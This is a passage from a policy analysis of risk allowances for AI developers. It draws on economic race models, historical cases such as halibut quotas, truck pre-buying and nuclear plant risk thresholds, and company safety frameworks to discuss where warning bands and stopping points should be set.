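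A developer gains by breaking the slowdown if the lag is longer than 0.61. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives any lag if the hazard is high enough, but that no lag is short enough to sustain it if the hazard is low enough.

Under an allowance, a developer could use the same secrecy to prepare a rush. If the regulator deducts points only at release, a developer can finish several models in secret and release them all just below the trigger, so the regulator learns of the rush only after it is over. Deducting some of the points when training begins would give the regulator earlier notice.

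A hard stop also weakens the threat that rivals will retaliate against a rush by racing later. If a developer rushes at 90 points and the stop then lasts forty months, its rival has no release soon afterwards in which to retaliate. Developers that expect a rush at the end also have less to lose by rushing slightly earlier, and the same reasoning can then apply to still earlier releases. This is a good argument for warning bands, because developers can still make releases after every trigger except the last, and so can respond to a rival that rushed.

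### More than two developers

The stopping point in *Racing to Ruin* applies to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop. Fudenberg and Koh analyze the effects of late news and distrust only for two firms, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also models only two. Restraint is probably harder with more firms. A developer that gives each of its three rivals an independent 90 percent chance of holding back can be only 73 percent confident that all three will.

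Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows for any number of labs. Each decides how much of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. A lab that gets to expert-beating AI earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. Gan asks how much a month's delay must take off the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole race, before a lab accepts the delay. With N labs that behave alike, the answer is

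N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. The second is the pull of the prize, which grows with the number of rivals a lab can take it from. If one rule sets the same speed for every lab, the labs together need a reduction of only r. With three labs, r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, a racing lab requires a reduction of 0.0825, thirty-three times as much as under the common rule.

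| Who sets the pace | Length of the race in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 14.6 | 81% |
| One rule for three labs | 69 | 6% |

The comparison between rows is more informative than the figures themselves, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an AI Futures Project scenario, then chose κ so that three labs would race at that speed.

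The effect of extra labs can also reverse. The table assumes that, at a given speed, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are, so each lab's share shrinks as others join. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard, the pull of the prize is strongest with three labs and then weakens, and each lab may slow down as more enter. Total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a more fragmented industry is more dangerous. In its model, adding firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed, and beyond a certain market size firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

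Gan's model also gives an idea of how much separate allowances could achieve. In the closest case, each lab counts the whole hazard of its own research but still competes for the prize. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent, which is far above the 6 percent under a common rule. The comparison is rough because a separate allowance sets a fixed limit, whereas labs in the model only take more of the risk into account. Even so, it suggests that a regulator who divides the allowance would still have to deal with the race for customers.

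One lab's restraint is a poor substitute for a rule, because when one lab slows down, the others slow down only partly. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also has a limited effect. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the labs put all the rest into racing, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. Warning bands that require better testing but don't limit the pace of releases could have the same problem.

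### Whether fear of disaster is enough

Greater danger makes firms more cautious in both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, a higher shared risk widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy at a loss. The results probably differ because of what happens to the loser. When the winner takes nearly everything, a firm that holds back gets little and still faces any disaster its rival causes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers countries instead, and argues that self-interest could lead two rival states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

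For a regulator with a tight allowance, this disagreement matters less than it seems. A rushed release carries only 0.03 percentage points more risk than a careful one. If hurrying gains a developer 2 units, as in the first version of the game, fear of losing the company would outweigh that gain only if the company were worth more than about 6,700 units, the value of 670 careful releases. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms slow down because they face dangers hundreds of times greater. Executives may care about more than profits, which would make restraint easier, but a regulator can't count on it. If the whole allowance is 1 percent, developers' fear of disaster will do little to prevent a rush, so the rule has to make hurrying unprofitable.

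## What happened before other known limits

Fishing crews, truck buyers and landowners have faced limits they knew about in advance, and economists have measured how many of them hurried to act before those limits took effect. Fishing is the closest comparison to a shared risk allowance, because a fishery often closes for everyone once boats have caught a fixed total.

### A catch limit shared by every boat

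Canada and the United States have managed Pacific halibut together since the 1920s through a joint commission, whose staff tell its history in *A hundred years of Pacific halibut management* (2024). The commission began with a winter closure in 1924. William Thompson, its first director, had warned years earlier that boats might fish harder during the rest of the year, and the closure did little to protect the fish. From 1932 the commission therefore limited each year's total catch in its main areas, and closed an area once boats reached the limit.

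The crews in effect faced a hard stop on a shared allowance. Another boat could catch any fish they left in the water, and they could sell anything they landed before the closure. They raced to catch fish first, and by the early 1950s the season in the southern part of the fishery lasted less than a month.

They also overshot the limit. The commission had to give the fleet 12 to 18 days' notice of a closure, so it had to guess when boats would reach the limit. From 1932 to 1976, catches in British Columbia and southeast Alaska exceeded the limit 78 percent of the time. They exceeded it by more than 10 percent 29 percent of the time. In the running example, a 10 percent excess is an overshoot of 10 points, close to the 12 points that result when four developers rush at once.

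The crews did slow themselves down for a while. In 1956 they began a voluntary system of lay-ups, in which each boat sat idle between trips, and by the early 1960s the season had grown to several months. In the 1970s high prices drew many new and part-time fishermen who didn't know what the lay-ups were for or disagreed with the rules. The fleet gave up the system in 1977. Four AI developers might find such an agreement easier to keep, but a newcomer could break it in the same way.

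The race then got much worse. Alaska's fleet grew from 1,000 vessels in 1975 to 3,600 in 1983, and a new type of hook more than doubled catch rates. By the mid-1980s, boats took most of the harvest in Alaska's most productive areas in two or three 24-hour openings, even though halibut were near record abundance. In 1987 the commission refused to allow another 24-hour opening because it feared the fleet would exceed the limit.

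Canada limited its fleet to 435 vessels in 1979, but owners hired larger crews and bought better gear, and by 1990 the season was down to ten days. Having fewer boats didn't remove the reason to race, since each could still take what the others left. The same could happen in AI, where people sometimes assume that a handful of companies will restrain themselves more easily than a crowd.

Dividing up the catch ended the race. Canada gave each vessel its own quota in a trial that began in 1991, and Alaska followed in 1995. Crews could then fish when they liked, and in recent years catches have come close to the limits but rarely exceeded them. In a 1994 survey, only 23 percent of Alaskan captains thought that quotas would make them better off.

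Predictions about individual fishing quotas were probably too pessimistic, because fishing slowly turned out to pay. In the years when only Canada had individual quotas for halibut, its fishermen could sell fresh fish over a long season. They earned about 60 percent more per pound than Alaskans, who landed theirs all at once. An AI developer that waits usually loses customers instead, so separate allowances for developers would have to work without this financial reward.

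Halibut is only one fishery, and its fleet, hooks and prices all changed while the limits were in force. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe a broader test they published in 2017. They matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted individual quotas, known as catch shares, with a similar fishery that had not. Comparing the pairs before and after the change, they found strong evidence that catch shares lengthen the season on average. Matching can't fully rule out that the fisheries that adopted quotas were already more likely to slow down.

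EDF's *Sharing the catch means more for everyone* cites a study by Grimm and colleagues in which the average fishing season grew from 63 to 245 days a year under catch shares. EDF is an environmental group that promotes catch shares, so it had a reason to pick a favourable figure.

Birkenbach and colleagues were surprised to find a few fisheries where catch shares made the season shorter. These tended to involve cheaper fish in places where boats catch several species. Crews may rush to catch the cheap fish so they have time to catch the valuable ones more carefully. A developer with its own allowance might rush its minor models in the same way, but it would have less reason to, because a rushed release uses extra points, while a pound of fish caught in a hurry uses no extra quota.

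Quotas can also cause a rush before they begin. The halibut commission's staff think some people applied for Alaskan licences in the 1980s because they expected quotas and hoped to profit from a share. A regulator that announces it will divide the risk allowance according to each developer's past releases would likewise give developers a reason to release more before the division.

### Trucks bought before a new standard

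The US Environmental Protection Agency sets pollution standards for new trucks and largely leaves older ones alone. A haulage firm that buys just before a new standard takes effect can therefore run a cheaper, dirtier truck for years. Manufacturers can build more of these trucks to meet demand, so if firms hurry to buy them, it is because of the exemption and not a fixed supply.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, studied the EPA's 2007 standard for heavy trucks. They used monthly American sales from 1991 to 2015 and adjusted for economic output, the oil price, the year and the month. The EPA expected the standard to add about $3,230 to the price of a truck, which could cost well over $100,000. Manufacturers and analysts expected it to add $7,000 to $10,000. In the seven months before the standard, firms bought about 4,450 extra trucks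 a month, nearly a third of the 1991–2015 monthly average of about 14,400. In the seven months after it, they bought about 5,230 fewer a month.

In total, firms brought forward about 31,000 truck purchases. Sales later fell by about the same number, which suggests that firms mostly changed when they bought trucks, not how many they bought. A similar shift in AI releases would do more harm, because a model released early has had less testing, while buying a truck early doesn't make it a worse truck.

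These figures are less reliable than they look because Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had no comparison group. Canada adopted the standard at the same time, and Mexico soon followed. They also chose the seven-month window after seeing which months looked unusual, although they report similar results for other windows.

The date is a bigger problem. The paper has the standard taking effect in July 2007, but Work Truck's *One Year Later* (2008) gives January 1, 2007. If January is right, six of the seven months the paper counts as before the standard came after it. Dealers may still have been selling trucks with older engines then, which would explain high sales in early 2007. But because the calculation gives each year its own average, it would largely hide a boom that lasted through 2006.

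An earlier study, *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation* (Lam and Bausell, 2007), found a similar pattern. After the EPA brought forward a standard planned for 2004, truck production in the United States and Canada rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before firms had to comply. This study didn't have a comparison group either.

The consultancy ERM (2022) did use a comparison group, cars and light trucks, and found no evidence of early buying of heavy trucks before any of four standards, including the 2007 standard. Three environmental groups had commissioned the study, and Truckinginfo's *Environmental Group Says No Evidence of Truck Prebuys* reports that Kenny Vieth, an industry analyst, rejected the finding. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had decided against comparing trucks with cars because oil prices and the wider economy affect car sales differently. They also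 worked for an environmental group, EDF, which makes it harder to dismiss their result as industry lobbying. A rush before 2007 seems more likely than not, but the figure of 31,000 is too uncertain to rely on.

Sweden's government announced seven months in advance that it would raise road taxes on high-emission cars and subsidise low-emission ones. *Anticipation Effects in Vehicle Markets* uses official registration records to show that households and firms brought forward purchases of dirtier cars in particular, which left the country with a dirtier fleet. Buyers of those cars had the most to gain by acting before the tax rose. If AI developers behave the same way before a warning band that requires outside checks, they will rush the models most likely to fail those checks.

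### Trees cut before the woodpeckers came

American law protects the habitat of an endangered species on private land once the animals live there. Until they arrive, the owner may cut down the trees that would attract them. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so an owner who cuts early can keep it away for decades. Federal guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. In the mid-1990s, protecting 200 acres of mature pine meant giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000.

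Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that government surveyors visited in 1984 and 1990. They counted the woodpecker colonies near each plot as a measure of how likely its owner was to face restrictions. The estimated chance that an owner cut a stand of 50-year-old trees in those six years was 44.1 percent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 percent with 171, the average for the region where the birds are most common. Trees in that region were also about three years younger when cut than trees in areas with few birds.

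A difference of 6.8 percentage points is modest, but Lueck and Michael suspect that a small number of owners made large changes. One of them, Ben Cone, began cutting his trees at 40 years old instead of 80. Lueck and Michael estimate that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres to avoid the law, enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. The region with the most birds had only 371 colonies in 1990.

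Most of the plots with many woodpeckers nearby were in one region, the Sandhills. Landowners there may have differed in other ways, and the calculation doesn't adjust separately for the region. The number of colonies within five miles also made no statistically significant difference, although the nearest birds ought to worry an owner most. Lueck and Michael attribute this to existing restrictions that kept owners of some of the closest plots from cutting. They also can't tell whether the law destroyed more habitat than it saved. But Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, separately found that owners close to woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear-cut it.

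Early cutting seems to have faded later. In a follow-up, Lueck (2004) found little evidence of it in the 1990s. By then the government had roughly halved the acreage that owners had to protect, and from 1995 it promised them no further restrictions if they looked after the birds they already had. The timing fits the idea that people stop rushing to act before a rule applies to them when they have less to lose from it, although timber markets and much else also changed in that decade.

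Some landowners cut their trees even though they didn't know when, or whether, the birds would come, so a regulator probably can't prevent a rush by keeping the trigger vague. News of a coming rule can produce a much more sudden reaction. When North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area in a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) described residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, also in North Carolina, cutting down mature pines after officials said they were looking for habitat to protect. Reason is a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for such rules, and its account is an anecdote about one town.

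### Drivers close to losing their licences

Drivers in Quebec collect penalty points for breaking traffic laws and lose their licence if they reach a fixed total, which was 12 until 1990 and 15 afterwards. Each driver has a separate allowance, and points count towards it for two years.

In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues (2009) followed a sample of drivers, initially 40,000, from 1983 to 1996. People with many points are usually worse drivers to begin with, so if the threat of losing a licence made no difference, the rate of new offences should keep rising with the number of points. It rose up to seven points and then fell. A driver with seven points who committed another two-point offence became about 19 percent less likely to offend again. Since that driver is probably more reckless than others with seven points, the threat's true effect is likely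 larger.

Few drivers get so close to the limit. According to Chandler's *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety* (2012), the earlier sample had just 16 people with 13 or 14 points. Chandler instead used the records of almost 3 million Quebec drivers and compared drivers with the same number of points, some of whom were about to have three points expire. Among those with 10 points, 12.2 percent of drivers whose points expired committed an offence in the next two months, compared with 8.1 percent of the others. Among those with 14 points, the figures were 10.7 and 5.9 percent.

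The second comparison probably overstates the effect. Chandler excluded anyone who lost a licence between 2006 and 2010, and measured offences during 2010. A driver who stays at 14 points and commits one more offence loses the licence and may drop out of the data, while a driver who has fallen to 11 can commit a three-point offence and remain. This bias affects the comparison at 10 points much less, and that comparison still shows that drivers take more care when they are closer to losing their licence.

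It is not clear that drivers near their points limit drive more safely. In Pinquet and colleagues' data, the risk of an accident kept rising until drivers had ten points. One explanation they offer is that drivers near the limit watch for speed radars without otherwise changing how they drive. A developer with little of its risk allowance left could similarly prepare a model for the assessor's tests without reducing its other dangers.

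Quebec's insurer also sends drivers a warning letter when they pass seven points. The improvement begins at that point, so some of it may come from the letter rather than the limit. Offences also fell by about 15 percent after the insurer began basing premiums on points in December 1992, though there was no group of unaffected drivers for comparison.

Penalty points for drivers support the idea that people are careful with an allowance nobody else can take. They provide little evidence about whether a developer will give up a profitable release, because a driver can drive for years without breaking the law, while every model release uses some of the developer's risk allowance.

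### Chips, models and shortened tests

Companies have already tried to stock up on AI chips before a restriction. The United States limited exports of the most powerful chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the A800, that the rules allowed. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter rules. Two months later the United States restricted the A800 too. Chips that had already arrived stayed in use, so buying early was valuable even without an announced date. However, companies everywhere were buying AI chips in 2023, so it's unclear how much these four would have bought anyway.

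Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but developers of models already on the market had until August 2, 2027 to comply. This exemption gave developers a reason to release just before the 2025 date, though probably a weak one. The exemption was temporary, the European Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, and a model released after the date faced extra duties instead of a ban. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the duties began to apply. If the exemption had been worth much to OpenAI, it could presumably have released the model a week earlier.

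One release isn't enough evidence to answer the question. A proper test would compare the number of releases before and after August 2 with the same weeks in other years. It would also check how long developers had tested each model, because releases can cluster in summer for reasons unrelated to the law.

Developers may also shorten tests when no legal limit is near. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and attributed the later change to more efficient tests. If the reports are right, competition alone was enough to shorten testing. The running example may therefore be too generous in assuming that releases are careful until the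 limit is near.

### How closely these cases resemble an AI allowance

The cases differ in the conditions that should produce a rush. In the table, "exempt" means people keep the benefit of what they did before the rule applied.

| Case | Shared limit? | Earlier activity exempt? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halibut under a total limit | Yes | Yes | Raced until seasons lasted days, and often exceeded the limit |
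| Halibut under individual quotas | No | Yes | Spread their fishing over a longer season |
| American trucks, 2007 | No | Yes | Probably bought early, though studies disagree |
| Woodpecker habitat, 1980s | No | Yes | Cut somewhat more timber, and cut it younger |
| Quebec penalty points | No | No | Committed fewer offences near the limit |
| Chinese chip orders, 2023 | No | Yes | Placed large orders before tighter rules |

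A hard stop on a shared allowance most resembles the halibut fishery before quotas. A developer in the running example has more reason to rush than a halibut crew did, because a developer that misses out waits forty months, while a crew could try again the next year. But a developer can only rush a model that is nearly finished, whereas a crew could sail as soon as the season opened. A regulator should therefore expect a burst of nearly finished models, not a race that grows every year as thousands of newcomers join.

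The truck and woodpecker cases are closer to a warning band that makes new releases more expensive and leaves existing models alone. They are also the best evidence that separate allowances won't prevent every rush. Truck buyers and landowners had no rivals who could use up their chance, but some still seem to have hurried because the rule spared whatever they finished before it applied. The halibut quotas ended the competition for fish, and crews who fished later in the season faced no new restriction.

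These cases support predicting a rush, but they don't show how many points it would use. Truck buyers changed their plans to save perhaps a tenth of the price of a truck, while many landowners did nothing with far more at stake. Ease of acting early probably explains much of the difference, since a haulage firm that needs a truck anyway loses little by ordering it six months sooner. For AI, that ease would depend on how many nearly finished models developers hold as the running total approaches a trigger. A regulator could ask them to report that number.

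## Deciding where the bands begin

A regulator that wants releases to end at 100 points has to act before the running total gets there, because some further risk is already on its way. The halibut commission faced the same problem when it had to announce each closure 12 to 18 days ahead. The distance between the first restriction and the limit should be at least:

rate of use × response lag + committed risk + margin for error

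The rate of use is the number of points developers use per month. The regulator should take the rate it expects just before the trigger is reached, when a rush could push use well above the average. The response lag is the time from crossing the trigger to the restriction taking effect, including any delay in updating the count.

Committed risk is the number of points that soon-to-be-released models will use even after the restriction takes effect, for instance because the regulator has already approved them. A model released during the lag counts toward the first term, so the regulator shouldn't also count it as committed risk. The margin for error covers the possibility that developers have used more of the allowance than the running total shows.

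In the running example, developers use 5 points a month. Suppose the lag is two months and one approved model is still to come. The first two terms are then 10 and 5 points, so if the running total were exact, the regulator could wait until 85 points to halt all other releases. The margin for error can easily exceed both terms. If the true total is 25 percent above the recorded one, developers have used up the allowance when the recorded total reaches 80 points, so the margin has to be 20.

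| True total exceeds the record by | Margin for error | Distance from the limit | Latest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| 10 percent | 9 | 24 | 76 |
| 25 percent | 20 | 35 | 65 |
| 100 percent | 50 | 65 | 35 |

An error of 100 percent is the earlier case, in which a release uses 10 points and assessors record 5. A regulator would struggle to defend a halt at 35 points if it only suspected that its estimates were that far off. Better measurement may help more than a faster response, because cutting the lag from two months to one saves 5 points, while cutting the error from 25 percent to 10 percent saves 11.

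These triggers are for a restriction that halts releases. If the first restriction only slows releases, the regulator still needs a stop later and has to place it by the same rule, using the slower rate.

### An earlier stop or a slower approach

Suppose the running total is 70, developers use 5 points a month, and every restriction takes two months to take effect. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that there are no committed models, the count has no errors, nobody rushes, and points accumulate steadily instead of 5 at a time.

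With a hard stop triggered at 100, the total reaches 100 after six months. Developers continue through the two-month lag and finish at 110. If the regulator moves the trigger to 90, the total reaches it after four months, and developers finish at 100 two months later.

Now suppose the regulator uses bands that halve the rate at 70 points and again at 85. Because of the lag, developers keep using 5 points a month until month 2, when the total is 80. They then use 2.5 a month, crossing 85 in month 4 and continuing at that rate until month 6, when the total is 90. After that they use 1.25 a month. The total reaches 100 in month 14, and a stop triggered then takes effect in month 16, at 102.5.

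| Rule | Final total | Months until releases end |
|---|---|---|
| Stop triggered at 100 | 110 | 8 |
| Stop triggered at 90 | 100 | 6 |
| Bands at 70 and 85, stop triggered at 100 | 102.5 | 16 |
| Bands at 70 and 85, stop triggered at 97.5 | 100 | 14 |

The early hard stop prevents overshoot completely, unlike the bands with a stop at 100. Overshoot is a poor reason to prefer bands, since a regulator can eliminate it by changing one number. With a stop at 97.5, the bands also finish at 100, and developers get the same six careful releases as under the early hard stop, but spread over fourteen months instead of six.

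The case for bands depends on how people use the extra time. Under the early hard stop, developers use the last 10 points on two releases in two months, whereas the bands make those points last eight months. If developers use that time to halve the risk of each release, from 5 points to 2.5, the 10 points allow four releases instead of two. If they don't, the public waits longer for the same two models and runs the same risk. The delay might still be useful because assessors could find a mistake in the running total while there are points left, but that is a weaker argument for slowing down a whole industry.

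Slower use also makes a wrong guess about the lag matter less. If restrictions take four months instead of two, a single stop at 90 lets the total reach 110, while the bands with a stop at 97.5 let it reach only 102.5. A regulator could guard against the longer lag with a single stop at 80, but if the lag was two months, the total would end at 90 with two releases unused.

### How nuclear plants set a warning level

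The closest working precedent comes from American nuclear plants. A plant's licence lists safety equipment that must be in working order while the reactor runs. If one of two redundant systems fails, the operator must repair it within a fixed time, such as seven days, or shut the reactor down. NEI 06-09, a set of guidelines from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, lets operators calculate a longer time based on the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the guidelines in 2007.

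The calculation starts from the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that the reactor's fuel suffers significant melting. A broken system raises this frequency above its normal level. Multiplying the increase by the time the system is out of service gives the added probability of core damage, which accumulates until the repair is finished. The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* requires the operator to take protective actions, such as postponing other risky work or speeding up the repair, when the added probability passes 1 in a million. The operator must finish the repair before the added probability reaches 1 in 100,000, or start shutting down. No repair may take longer than 30 days, even if the calculation allows more time.

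If a failure raises the core damage frequency by 2 in 10,000 per year, the added probability of core damage reaches 1 in a million after 1.8 days and 1 in 100,000 after about 18 days. If a second system were also out from the start and doubled the increase, those times would halve. After an unplanned change, the operator must recalculate within 12 hours, or sooner if the original repair time is shorter. Twelve hours is about 3% of the 18-day limit, whereas the two-month lag in the running example is 10% of the twenty months the whole allowance lasts.

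Applying the same ratio to the risk allowance would put the first band at 10 points instead of 70. At a steady rate of use, the first restriction would begin with nine tenths of the time left. Nuclear operators can accept such an early warning because the first actions impose little burden, and AI developers would probably accept an early band only if the same were true of its restrictions. NRC staff accepted the ratio of ten because it matched existing industry guidance on maintenance. They did not derive it from how long operators take to respond, so it doesn't show how far apart the levels should be.

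The risk count also restarts at zero with each repair, so a plant could stay within the limit every time and still build up a lot of risk over a year. Operators therefore have to check periodically that extended repairs add less than 1 in 100,000 per year to the core damage frequency, and that the total frequency stays below 1 in 10,000 per year. These yearly limits are more like an allowance than the single-repair limit is, although they also renew.

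Operators like the system. *Operational and Safety Benefits of Risk Informed Applications* (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2023) describes one plant that extended a 24-hour limit to 71 hours, which avoided a shutdown when electricity demand was high. The institute represents the industry, so it had good reason to choose favorable cases.

NRC staff looked more critically at the estimates behind such decisions. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Configuration Control Initiative* (Zoulis, 2023) summarises their visits to eight plants, five of which had approval for these calculated repair times. The staff thought the plants generally kept their risk models up to date well enough. But one plant had counted two failures of its emergency diesel generators in a period for which an industry database showed six, and had not documented why it left out the rest. Another had not updated its failure data since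 2016 because, it said, it had been busy setting up risk-based programmes, including the calculated repair times, which depend on those data.

The plants volunteered for these visits, which were not inspections, so the staff may have seen better practice than is typical. Undercounting failures also doesn't necessarily cause an equal error in the estimated risk of core damage. But nuclear engineers can count actual diesel generator failures, while AI assessors have no comparable record of catastrophes. If a plant can still miss four failures out of six, an AI regulator should allow a generous margin.

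The NRC has since given its inspectors more to check. Under its *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), they verify that a plant has recognised which risk band it is in, has taken the actions for that band, and tracks the cumulative risk from extended repairs over 52 weeks. They also check that the normal level of risk the plant uses to measure increases doesn't already include equipment out for maintenance. Otherwise, each new failure would seem to add less risk than it does.

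The inspectors can give low priority to cases more than a factor of ten below a threshold, and should give high priority to plants that use new methods or have changed key assumptions. An AI regulator with few assessors might want to copy this, but nearly every estimate of AI risk would count as using a new method and so get high priority.

### Alert thresholds at AI companies

AI companies already use something like the first term of the distance rule. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test its models often enough to have notice before they reached a dangerous level of capability. Each set of these "early warning evaluations" was to have an alert threshold, a result at which a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level has to cover the progress a model can make between tests, just as the distance rule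 has to cover the points developers use during the lag.

Google DeepMind measured this gap in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, the company's first policy called for a buffer of at least six times the effective compute, with new tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a sixfold buffer would last about nine months. Such a buffer depends on dangerous abilities not appearing suddenly within one sixfold increase.

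A model might also set off the alert before its safeguards are ready. Google DeepMind would then pause development or deployment, or take other steps, such as running more precise early warning tests. More testing is a sensible first response because it can reduce the margin for error. But it also lets a company keep testing until it gets a result it likes, so under an allowance the regulator should keep the restriction in place during the extra tests.

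Google DeepMind (2025) later said that it also applies safeguards before models reach its critical levels. In April 2026 it added a set of lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that a model at one of these levels gets a proportionate assessment and safeguards once the risk is significant but not yet critical. In those areas the company now has something close to a warning band, though it applies to the abilities of individual models rather than the total risk from all of them.

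An alert has to be set relative to a limit, and companies have mostly left their limits vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over major steps such as a pause. The scores depend partly on judgement, and they measure how closely companies follow the framework of Campos and colleagues, some of whom also did the scoring. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have revised their policies since then.

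### What the regulator needs to know

A shared running total requires information from every developer, in a form that assessors can add up. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases. They concluded that a trigger works only if people have agreed on what they are counting and somebody holds the data.

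One of the cases was a surge of sexual deepfakes that peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. No single image was serious enough to meet the criteria, but together they qualified because the scheme judges incidents with a common cause as a group. European rules already require financial firms to treat computer failures this way, but Gomez and colleagues found no such provision in California's SB 53. The scheme's own designers ran the test, and on only ten cases, so it shows how existing rules could miss an incident but not how often they would.

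The same thing could happen to a risk allowance. Suppose all four developers use a similar safeguard, and each finds that it fails more often than expected. Each concludes that its own models carry 1 point more risk than assessors recorded, and decides this is too little to report. The running total is then 4 points too low, almost as much as a whole release adds. The regulator should therefore ask for small findings as well as large ones, and sort them by cause.

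A regulator also has to make companies' findings comparable. OpenAI has published the share of users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured how often conversations with its models have "disempowerment potential". The two measures overlap, but nobody can add them together. Both concern harms well short of catastrophe, but a regulator would have the same difficulty combining four companies' separate tests of whether a model can help build a weapon.

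Some events should count toward the running total before they do any harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 treats the theft of a model as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report any case of smallpox immediately. Assessors should likewise raise the total as soon as they learn of a theft.

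Finally, the regulator needs each developer's plans for the next few months, because the right distance between a trigger and the limit depends on the rate of use. If developers go from 5 points a month to 10, they will use 20 points during a two-month lag instead of 10, and a trigger that was early enough in January may be too late by June. Nuclear operators deal with this by recalculating their deadline whenever conditions change. An AI regulator could also move its triggers, but this would make it harder for developers to plan and give them a new figure to argue about each month. It is probably better to fix the triggers in advance for the highest plausible rate, and accept that in most months they will be earlier than necessary.

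### How many bands to use

Nuclear plants commonly use four colours. In the scheme that *Configuration Risk Management* (Weglian, 2026) describes as typical, a plant is green until the added probability of core damage passes 1 in a million, yellow until 5 in a million, orange until 1 in 100,000 and red above that. In the running example, the triggers would be at 10, 50 and 100 points, which makes two warning bands and a limit.

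Each extra band adds less benefit than the last. The table uses the same assumptions as before, that each band halves the rate and a stop occurs at 100.

| Bands | Final total | Months until releases end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 8 |
| One, at 70 | 105 | 12 |
| Two, at 70 and 85 | 102.5 | 16 |
| Three, at 70, 85 and 95 | 101.25 | 18 |

The first two bands add four months each, and the third adds two. The third band also limits four developers to a combined total of one careful release every eight months, which they may see as little better than a stop. A different spacing would change these figures, but each band must be wide enough for its restriction to take effect before the next trigger is reached. At 5 points a month and a two-month lag, the first band must be at least 10 points wide. Each trigger also gives developers another number to lobby over. Two bands are probably enough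 for most purposes, and a regulator should have a specific reason to add a third.

The regulator should define the bands in points, not as multiples of the usual level of risk. Some nuclear plants have set yellow at twice their normal risk, orange at ten times and red at twenty. As Weglian points out, a plant that sets its thresholds this way crosses them more easily once it becomes safer. If AI bands were set the same way, developers who had made their releases less risky would face restrictions sooner than careless ones.

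### When a band should end

The running total normally only rises, but it can fall when assessors lower their estimates, for example because new tests show that an earlier model was less dangerous than they thought. If the total drops from 71 to 69, the regulator has to decide whether the band that begins at 70 still applies.

A warning band should end at a lower total than the one at which it starts, because a small drop may be only noise. Suppose the band starts at 70 and each estimate can be off by 3 points in either direction. If the true figure stays at 67, one estimate might be 70 and start the band, and the next might be 64. The regulator should therefore wait until the estimated total is below 64 before ending the band. In general, the gap between the two thresholds should be at least twice the usual error. Thermostats have a similar gap, turning the heating on at one temperature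 and off at a slightly higher one, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off.

Without a gap between the level where a band begins and the lower level where it ends, restrictions could start and stop from one month to the next, and developers could save their releases for the months in between. They would also have a strong motive to press assessors for a revision of a point or two. A lower exit level can keep restrictions in place for longer than turns out to be necessary, but the result is some months of delay, whereas ending a band too early lets developers use points that nobody can restore.

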